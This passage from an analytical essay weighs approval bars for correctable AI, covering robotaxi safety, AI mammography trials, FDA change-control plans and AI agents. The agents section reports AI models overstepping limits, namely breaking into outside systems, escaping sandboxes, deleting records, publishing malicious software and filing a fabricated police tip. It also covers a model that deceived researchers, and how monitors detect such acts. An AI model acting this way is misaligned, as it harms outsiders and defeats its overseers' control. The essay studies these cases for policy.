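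The distinction fits the developer better, because its product causes some of the harm and it has a special duty to the people hurt. Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide," and they want the law to treat negligent driving by a computer the same way. This is a good argument for liability after a crash, but it doesn't show that the car should have stayed off the road. A city can be liable when one of its ambulance drivers negligently runs a red light and still be right to operate ambulances.

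German policy has treated these questions separately. In 2017 a government ethics commission concluded that automated driving was justifiable only if it promised less total harm than human driving. But the commission was much less willing to let a car trade one person's life for another's in an unavoidable crash, and it opposed sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk.

A regulator could also give the distinction some weight without treating it as absolute, by counting each serious crash involving a driverless car as w times as bad as one involving a human driver. The car would then need a serious crash rate below 1/w of the human rate, so a weight of 2 would require it to be more than twice as safe as a human driver. A car that is 10% safer fails if w is above 1.11, while Waymo's serious-injury record passes if w is below about 19. This is a real argument for setting the entry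 bar above the human baseline, but it doesn't depend on correctability, since it would apply equally to a car that nobody could update.

### What the car replaces

Waiting leads to more deaths only if the system is already better than the people it would replace and would in fact replace them. Waymo's cars are already better than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries on city streets, but their record isn't enough to determine whether keeping them off freeways increases or reduces deaths.

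The second condition depends on how passengers would otherwise travel. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. If the passengers had driven themselves, most of those empty miles wouldn't have been driven. If the same share applies to the whole fleet, 208 million Waymo miles would replace only about 108 million human-driven ones, and a year's pause would lead to about 21 additional serious-injury crashes instead of 42. If the passengers had used human taxi drivers, who also travel empty between fares, the number would be closer to 42.

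Waymo argues that its cars could increase total crashes only if they increased total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. The margin is actually larger, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. But that margin exists only where the cars replace human driving. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train ride adds a car to the road without preventing any crash by a human driver. Pausing the service could lead to a death if a passenger drove home drunk instead.

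## Medical AI: better than the clinician, and approved to change

A robotaxi does all the driving, but most medical AI does only part of a clinician's job. For example, the software assesses a scan and a radiologist decides what to do about it. So the claim that a system is better than a clinician can mean several things. Researchers can compare clinicians who use the software with clinicians who don't, or test the software alone against clinicians. They can also compare the software with whatever the patient would otherwise get, which may be a long wait.

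These comparisons can have different results. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers. A program finds 70 on its own, but 10 of those are cancers the radiologist missed. The program is worse than the radiologist, but the radiologist would find 90 by following up all its correct warnings. Another program might find 85 on its own but not help radiologists find any more, because they dismiss its warnings about the cancers they missed.

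### Radiologists using AI

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. The human baseline there is high, because in Sweden and Germany two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast).

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system scored scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

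*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis of the trial, which an expert panel reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

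| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not. There were only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading on this measure, and it did.

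AI support also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. That is close to the 45% cut the procedure would produce if one woman in ten scored 10, since radiologists would then do 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany's national screening programme. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. With AI, they also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The software marked scans it classified as normal and prompted radiologists to look again if they had cleared a scan it classified as highly suspicious.

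The German radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that affected the results. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists read the scans and for the software's prediction, but only random assignment accounts for unmeasured differences. The randomized MASAI trial is therefore better evidence that the AI caused the improvement, and PRAIM adds evidence that the improvement would carry over to ordinary practice.

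The two studies also show how much a human baseline can vary. Radiologists working without AI recalled about 3.8% of women in Germany and about 2.0% in Sweden. The programmes invite different age groups, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a rule that AI must not recall more women than radiologists do would be nearly twice as strict in Sweden as in Germany.

Both studies tested radiologists who were using AI. A radiologist looked at every scan in MASAI, including those the software rated as lowest risk, so the results don't show that the software could do the work alone.

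### The software alone

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) comes closer to testing AI by itself. Researchers ran two versions of the system used in MASAI on old scans from Norway's screening programme and compared the scores with the women's outcomes. Given one woman with cancer and one without, the newer version would score the one with cancer higher about 93% of the time.

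However, a good ranking doesn't guarantee good decisions. If one woman in ten scores 10, a service that recalled them all would recall 10,000 women in every 100,000, about five times as many as Swedish radiologists do. It would also miss more than half of the interval cancers, because the newer version gave only 44.5% of them the top score. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at screening, in which case no reader could have found them all.

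The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. The newer version did no better on interval cancers, of which the older version had flagged 45.0%. The update therefore made the software agree more often with radiologists about cancers they had already found, but did not help it find the ones they had missed. Although the totals for interval cancers were similar, the newer version could also have missed some that the older one flagged, which would be negative flips.

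The researchers noted that several AI systems had reached almost the same accuracy on Norwegian data, and suggested that software working alone may be near its limit. If they are right, further retraining will help patients less than finding better ways for radiologists and software to work together. A regulator who set a very high standard for approval, expecting that developers could always meet it by retraining, might then keep useful software out of use permanently.

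### A year's delay in breast screening

MASAI's early results let us estimate the effect of a delay. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

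If a health service that screens 100,000 women a year delays using AI for a year, then on these figures its radiologists will find about 100 fewer cancers at screening and recall about 200 fewer women than they would have with it. Most of those extra recalls would have been worthwhile, because the false-alarm rates with and without AI round to the same figure, so they differ by fewer than 100 women.

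Those 100 cancers don't all represent serious harm. Some would cause symptoms within two years, and radiologists would find others at the next screening, when treatment might be harder. The rest would never make the women ill. Finding a cancer like this is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery, drugs and fear.

In the trial's final results, AI led to about 140 extra cancers found and 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that about 15% of the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. The trial can't yet show how many of the others were harmless.

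The European expert panel thinks most of the additional detection was beneficial, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That is only moderately reassuring, since a cancer that will never cause trouble is also likely to be small and confined to the breast. Fewer advanced cancers later on would be better evidence. AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours among the interval cancers in the AI group, but that figure is based on even fewer cases than the overall 12% fall, which could also be due to chance.

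If 20 of the 100 cancers were overdiagnosed, the year's delay would mean a later diagnosis for 80 women and would spare 20 from needless treatment. If earlier diagnosis saved one in 20 of those 80 women, the delay would lead to four deaths. The delay does the same kind of harm as keeping a safer car off the road, but the harm is much harder to measure.

Waiting also had some value. In the 2023 interim results, the increase in detection narrowly missed statistical significance, and nobody yet knew whether fewer human readers would lead to more interval cancers. A service that waited about two and a half years for the final results missed the chance to detect, at the interim rate, 250 cancers earlier. It could have kept most of the benefit by starting at once and having a second radiologist read a random tenth of the low-scoring scans. If the second readers had kept finding cancers that the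 first had missed, the service could have gone back to double reading, provided it hadn't already cut the radiologists' jobs.

### How a regulator approves future changes

A hospital that buys the system today may get a newer version than the one in the trial, and the developer may retrain it again next year. Harm from a bad update would appear slowly. At MASAI's rate, about 155 of every 100,000 women screened would be diagnosed with an interval cancer over the following two years. An update that raised the rate by 10% would add about 16 cases, little more than the ordinary chance variation of about 12. A regulator therefore can't rely on patients' outcomes to reveal a bad update quickly, and has to judge most updates by tests before release.

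For years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, and manufacturers had to apply again to make a significant change. Congress changed the law in December 2022 to allow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews as part of the original application. Manufacturers can then make changes that follow the plan without applying again. The agency explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025.

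A plan has three parts. In the first, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make and says whether it will make them automatically or by hand, and whether every copy will get the same change.

The manufacturer then sets out how it will make and test each change. This protocol covers where new data will come from, what will trigger retraining, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn of the update. The manufacturer has to keep the test data away from the people developing the system. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave that change out.

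Finally, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show where it draws the line.

| Device | Change that a plan can cover | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that warns staff when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity close to the original | Predicting instability before it begins |
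| Software that helps primary-care staff assess skin lesions | Use on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients, tested by the agreed method | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

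In general, a plan can cover better performance at the same job, new sources of the same kind of data, and retraining for some of the patients the device already serves. It can't cover a change to the device's intended use, even one that looks like pure improvement. In the monitor example, retraining unexpectedly allows the software to predict instability before it starts, but the manufacturer can't market that ability without a new application, because the plan contained no test for it.

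The ventilator example also shows that one correction may not fix every copy. The manufacturer installs the retrained version only at the hospitals where it applies, so hospitals run different versions. A fault in one version may be absent from the others, and a repair that works in one hospital has to pass its tests again elsewhere.

The plan does not change the standard a device must meet to enter the market. The FDA still requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective or, for many devices, evidence that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Because the second test compares the device with another device, the manufacturer may never have to show that its software is better than a clinician. A manufacturer that wants to retrain its product must supply more evidence about its methods at the start, but it can then make improvements sooner.

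A plan doesn't require the manufacturer to correct its software, either, and the FDA doesn't treat skipping a change the plan allows as a breach. Other rules on faulty devices still apply, but a company could get permission to retrain its software every year and then not update it for five years while patients and scanners changed.

Plans are also optional, as FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). Most manufacturers have not used them so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024 (about one in six). Manufacturers can still change the other devices, but a significant change needs a new application. Regulators elsewhere may follow the American approach. An international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF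 details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Bio-creep

A manufacturer can follow its plan exactly and still end up with worse software, because an update usually only has to be "non-inferior," meaning not worse than the old version by more than a set margin.

Regulators allow a margin because it is impractical to prove that a new version is no worse at all. Suppose two versions disagree on 5% of cancers. To show that the new version finds at most one percentage point fewer, a manufacturer would need scans of roughly 3,100 cancers, about as many as radiologists would find by screening half a million women. With a margin of five points, it would need only about 125, so manufacturers have good reason to ask for wide margins.

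Now suppose that the first version finds 90% of cancers, and each update may lose one percentage point compared with the version before it.

| Version | Sensitivity | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | | |
| First update | 89% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second update | 88% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Fifth update | 85% | 1 point | 5 points |
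| Tenth update | 80% | 1 point | 10 points |

Every update passes, but after ten updates the share of cancers the system finds has fallen by ten percentage points. In a group of 100,000 women with 600 cancers, the system misses six more cancers with each update, too few for anyone to notice, and 60 more after all ten.

Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, pointed out that the danger is greater for software because updates are quick and easy to make. They simulated a manufacturer whose proposed updates each made the software slightly worse at either finding disease or clearing healthy people, and slightly better at the other. A company might propose such updates without bad faith, to make its product cheaper or simpler.

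When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity fell by almost as much. Feng and colleagues designed the simulation to provoke bio-creep, so these figures show what the rule would allow but are weak evidence of how often real products get worse.

The simplest remedy is to compare every update with a fixed reference version. If the updates in the table are compared with the original version, which has 90% sensitivity, the first passes and the second fails. In the simulation, testing against the first version kept the final sensitivity at 77.9%.

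A fixed reference also has a weakness if the software improves. If the original finds 80% of cancers and a later version finds 90%, an update that finds only 79% would still be within one point of the original, despite losing all the progress since. In another simulation, where proposed updates sometimes improved the software and sometimes made it worse, testing only against the first version led to a final sensitivity of 74.9%, compared with about 80% under the stricter rules.

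The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. These comparisons protect the original level of performance but not later gains. They would catch a sudden drop from 90% to 79%, but software that had improved to 90% could still slip to 79% over eleven updates, each one point worse than the last. Feng and colleagues' remedy protects later gains by requiring each update to pass a comparison with every version the regulator has approved.

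Their strict rule can delay updates that would benefit patients, much as long safety tests would delay repairs to driverless cars. In a simulation where a manufacturer kept retraining a poor first model on more and more data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% when the regulator allowed every update and 82.5% under the strict rule.

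Versions are also harder to compare when patients or equipment change. If a hospital buys new scanners, the original version's old score no longer shows how well it would perform today, so the manufacturer has to keep that version and run it on current scans. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier method controls errors only if the data stay much the same over time, and it develops methods for data that change.

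*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how one company used its plan to retrain Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs without surgery. The retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and its results for each subgroup of patients could not fall below the previous version's by more than a set margin. The fixed targets limit the overall decline. The subgroup tests matter because an average can hide harm to one group, as it did in the biased health-care algorithm. But these tests compare each version only with the one before it, so a subgroup's results could still decline slowly.

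### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Another company's AI could already renew nearly 200 common medicines in the state. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how supervision will loosen in stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and then checks only a weekly sample. The system can prescribe only a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

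These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If none of the first 100 patients gets a harmful prescription, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% for the true rate. After 500 patients, the limit is 0.6%.

Weekly sampling is weaker still. Suppose the system treats 200 people a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and the system makes a particular mistake with one patient in 50. The physician has about a one in three chance of seeing the mistake in any given week, while on average four patients a week receive the wrong treatment.

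Correctability explains little of this schedule. A senior doctor might supervise a new colleague in the same way, approving each decision at first, then reviewing the notes, then checking a few cases a week. Both are supervised this way because nobody yet knows how good the newcomer is. The low stakes probably matter too, since a patient who reacts badly to an acne cream can usually stop using it. That makes reviewing a prescription afterwards safer here than for chemotherapy.

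The FDA seems to be thinking along similar lines in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed risk scale depends on how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output are. Neither factor measures how easily the developer can fix the device. Utah's stages gradually increase the system's independence, while the short list of treatments keeps the consequences of a mistake small.

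Correctability might still help justify the loosening, since the state can stop the pilot if the weekly checks go badly. But it is also a reason for caution that wouldn't apply to a new doctor. If Nolla retrains the system after the 500th patient, the physician checking a weekly sample will be supervising a version that never went through the first two stages. A schedule designed around correctability would return the system to closer supervision after each major update, perhaps for another 100 patients.

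## AI agents: setting a bar for systems that act

Utah could limit its prescribing system to a short list of acne treatments. An agent that works on a computer rarely has such narrow limits. If a company asks one to fix a slow website, the agent may read files, run commands, change settings and email a supplier before it finishes. Nobody can list in advance everything it might do, and a faster website doesn't prove that every step was acceptable.

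### Counting an agent's errors

Researchers can count a car's crashes per million miles. Agents have no agreed equivalent of the mile, and counting errors per action can mislead.

Suppose an agent makes one serious error in every 100,000 actions, such as deleting the wrong folder or sending a confidential file to the wrong person. An employee with the same error rate who takes 100 actions a day would make one every 1,000 days, or about one every three years. Most employers would be happy with that. An agent that takes a million actions a day at the same rate would make ten serious errors every day.

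These errors don't make the system worse than the employee, because it does as much work as 10,000 employees, who would also make ten serious errors a day between them. If the system replaces those employees, the number of errors stays the same. But if it does work that nobody would have paid a person to do, all ten errors are additional, and the company has to weigh them against the value of the extra work.

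An agent may also need more actions than a person to do the same job. If an employee books a trip in 20 actions and an agent with the same error rate per action takes 200, the agent makes ten times as many errors per trip. Over 1,000 actions, it has about a 1% chance of making a serious error.

An incident rate can vary enormously depending on which records are counted. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It had found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one incident in 47,000 records. A later search of 481 million records, which covered many other kinds of testing and training, found four incidents, or one in 120 million. Both rates are correct, although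 the first is more than 2,500 times the second.

Even a very low published failure rate can allow many failures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives the rate of attempts to get around restrictions as under 0.01% of the model's outputs. At a million outputs a day, that could mean nearly 100 attempts.

Error rates for human workers are even harder to find. Employees also delete the wrong files, overpay suppliers and ignore security rules, but their employers seldom publish how often. Britain's data protection regulator counts the breaches that organisations report to it, and emails sent to the wrong person are among the most common. These figures can't be turned into an error rate, because they leave out unreported mistakes and the emails that reached the right person.

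A company could measure its own baseline by giving employees and agents the same tasks and having reviewers grade the results without knowing who did the work. By the rule of three, it would need 300,000 actions without a serious error to show that the rate of serious errors was below one in 100,000. The system in the example could take that many actions in about seven hours, while 100 employees would need 30 days.

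The tests would also have to resemble real work. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Claude might behave as it did in the four incidents, and the company considers representative testing an unsolved research problem. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reported shortcomings in each of three ways to check whether models behave as intended: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

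### A false tip about a murder

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form on 18 July.

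The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam, and confirmed that they had never received it. But Anthropic didn't discover what Claude had done until 28 September, 72 days later, and it told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable."

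Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with several other cases. Claude had run commands on a university's server, obtained data that a state agency charged for, and exceeded the limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to persistence, its term for when Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact."

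The tip was a little different because Claude's instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. They ruled out only logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content. An office temp with the same instructions would almost certainly have known not to invent a witness statement about a murder. Waymo's cars failed similarly with the police officer's signals.

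More explicit instructions might have prevented some of these failures. But Anthropic also acknowledges that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a shared drive is unlikely to list everything it must not touch.

Anthropic responded by changing Claude's training and switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirmed that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also built tools that, in testing, blocked every case in the report. That is a useful regression test, but it doesn't show that the tools would block a new kind of misconduct. Switching off internet access is more like Waymo's freeway suspension, because it works even if nobody understands the cause. But it makes the evaluations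 less realistic, so Anthropic learns less from them about what Claude would do on real websites.

### Correction starts with detection

Once Anthropic knew about the problem, it could cut off internet access without waiting for a new version of Claude. Most of the delay came before anyone knew. The table shows how much detection matters for a system that takes a million actions a day and makes ten serious errors.

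| Time before someone stops the system | Actions in that time | Expected serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | About 400 | 0.004 |
| 2.5 hours | About 104,000 | 1 |
| 72 days | 72 million | 720 |

Cutting repair time from a week to an hour would prevent about 70 errors, while cutting detection time from 72 days to one day would prevent 710.

The other two times in the table come from OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, one of its agents in training sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but someone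 still has to decide to give that instruction.

A check before each action can prevent harm. Anthropic has built software that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such checks are useful only if they don't raise too many false alarms. If a check wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million daily actions, people would have to review 1,000 false alarms to find ten real errors. At five minutes each, that would take about ten people all day, and they might start dismissing alerts too quickly. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

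Keeping records doesn't guarantee detection either. In its first search, Anthropic missed an incident from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. The company found it in August, while assembling records for METR, a research organisation that was preparing an independent investigation.

### What correction cost and achieved

Anthropic had begun searching its records after a more serious incident at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got out of an isolated environment during security tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

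In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of an exercise, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The models were running without the security safeguards of released versions, and a configuration mistake had connected the exercises to the internet, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often customers' agents do such things. But they show the limits of retraining, which can't restore the deleted records or take back the software.

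The corrections also disrupted the developers' work far more than a quick update would have. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July disclosures. That spring, it had already frozen its training environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of them for problems, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But during this effort the company gave too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

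Anthropic later recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke this behaviour, so these rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary work. The newer models had clearly improved, but the problem wasn't fixed. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, although its experiments suggested that additional alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend) had helped.

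### The bars developers now apply

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

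Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI cancelled the model even though it had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In testing, the new model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. These faults are more dangerous when a model works without help, because people have fewer chances to intervene.

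OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, ties the bar to what a model can reach. A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and then to public release, and it must pass a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Staff can then give the model access to the internet, internal messages and source code, as 日本時事新聞 explains, so OpenAI tests beforehand whether the model tends to evade safety restrictions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

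These stages cover models that a rule would miss if it applied only when a company releases a product. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so it would never have faced a release test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them. OpenAI would like this documentation to be as rigorous as it is in aviation or nuclear power, but acknowledges that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly as models improve.

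Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

This is stricter than what most employers expect of people. Employees often bend minor rules to get their work done, and unions sometimes organise a "work-to-rule," in which staff slow work down by following every rule exactly. Correctability gives some reason to treat agents differently, because if an agent stops and reports that a bad rule is blocking its work, someone can change the rule for every copy. But Microsoft's standard might not have prevented the false tip to the Philadelphia police, since Claude's instructions didn't forbid it to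 submit forms.

Anthropic has also slowed its own development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. He also wants it to limit how fast companies advance, including how far AI can speed up its own development.

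Critics doubt that companies should decide these things for themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position can gain from rules that slow its competitors. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but said they showed the need for independent verification. METR's investigation is a step toward that, since Anthropic has given METR wide access to records and staff. But outsiders would need similar access before a release to judge whether a model had met the company's bar.

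### What people lose by waiting

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued strongly against delay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He compared blocking AI that would have saved lives to murder. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, is more moderate. It calls continued development imperative, partly because AI is already helping people find treatments for diseases, but it also supports limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

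In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still argues for slowing down so that safety work can keep up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

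These claims are about AI progress as a whole. When a developer withholds one agent, people lose only the benefit it would have had over whatever does the work in the meantime. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a better model.

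Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks a month. The withheld model would finish 800 without help, the available model finishes 700, and an employee needs two hours to finish each remaining task. A month's delay costs the company 200 extra hours of work, or $10,000 at $50 an hour. If the withheld model would have taken one more unauthorised action than the available model over those tasks, the delay is worthwhile when such an action does more than $10,000 of harm on average. The company would benefit from early release, but much of the harm might fall on outsiders like Hugging Face.

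Sometimes neither a weaker model nor a person can do the work of a model that is held back. OpenAI argues that defenders have only a short time to find and fix security flaws with AI before attackers have equally good tools. Keeping a capable model from everyone would waste some of that time. Developers can waste less of it by giving access to a few vetted users first, as OpenAI does with its Daybreak programme for security specialists. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first.

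Delaying training is harder to assess, because it affects models that don't exist yet. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and the delay doesn't apply to its competitors.

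If beneficial capabilities arrive later by a similar amount, the delay causes far fewer deaths than its length suggests. Suppose AI will eventually help cure a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. A cure that arrived six weeks later would mean about 11,500 more deaths, but one that arrived two and a half days later would mean about 700. Those deaths would still be a serious harm if the delay achieved nothing. The main benefit has to come from Anthropic's six extra weeks of work on security and alignment, because two or three days would make little difference to anyone else's preparations.

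### Matching the bar to what people can undo

A single bar for every agent would be too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others. The incidents suggest that the bar should depend on how much of an agent's work people can reverse, as well as how easily the developer can change the agent.

Drafting code for review is the easiest case. A draft changes nothing until someone accepts it, and programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code. If the agent works in an environment isolated from live systems, a company can reasonably use one that makes more mistakes than its programmers, as long as checking its drafts takes less time than writing the code.

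The reviewers' time then limits how many drafts the company can safely accept. Suppose the drafts contain ten serious errors a day and reviewers catch nine. If the company accepts ten times as many drafts and the hurried reviewers catch only half the errors, 50 a day will get through instead of one. The company should therefore accept more drafts only if its reviewers have time to check them properly. Automatic checks can help. OpenAI generally requires staff who use its programming agent to run a check that sends risky actions back to them.

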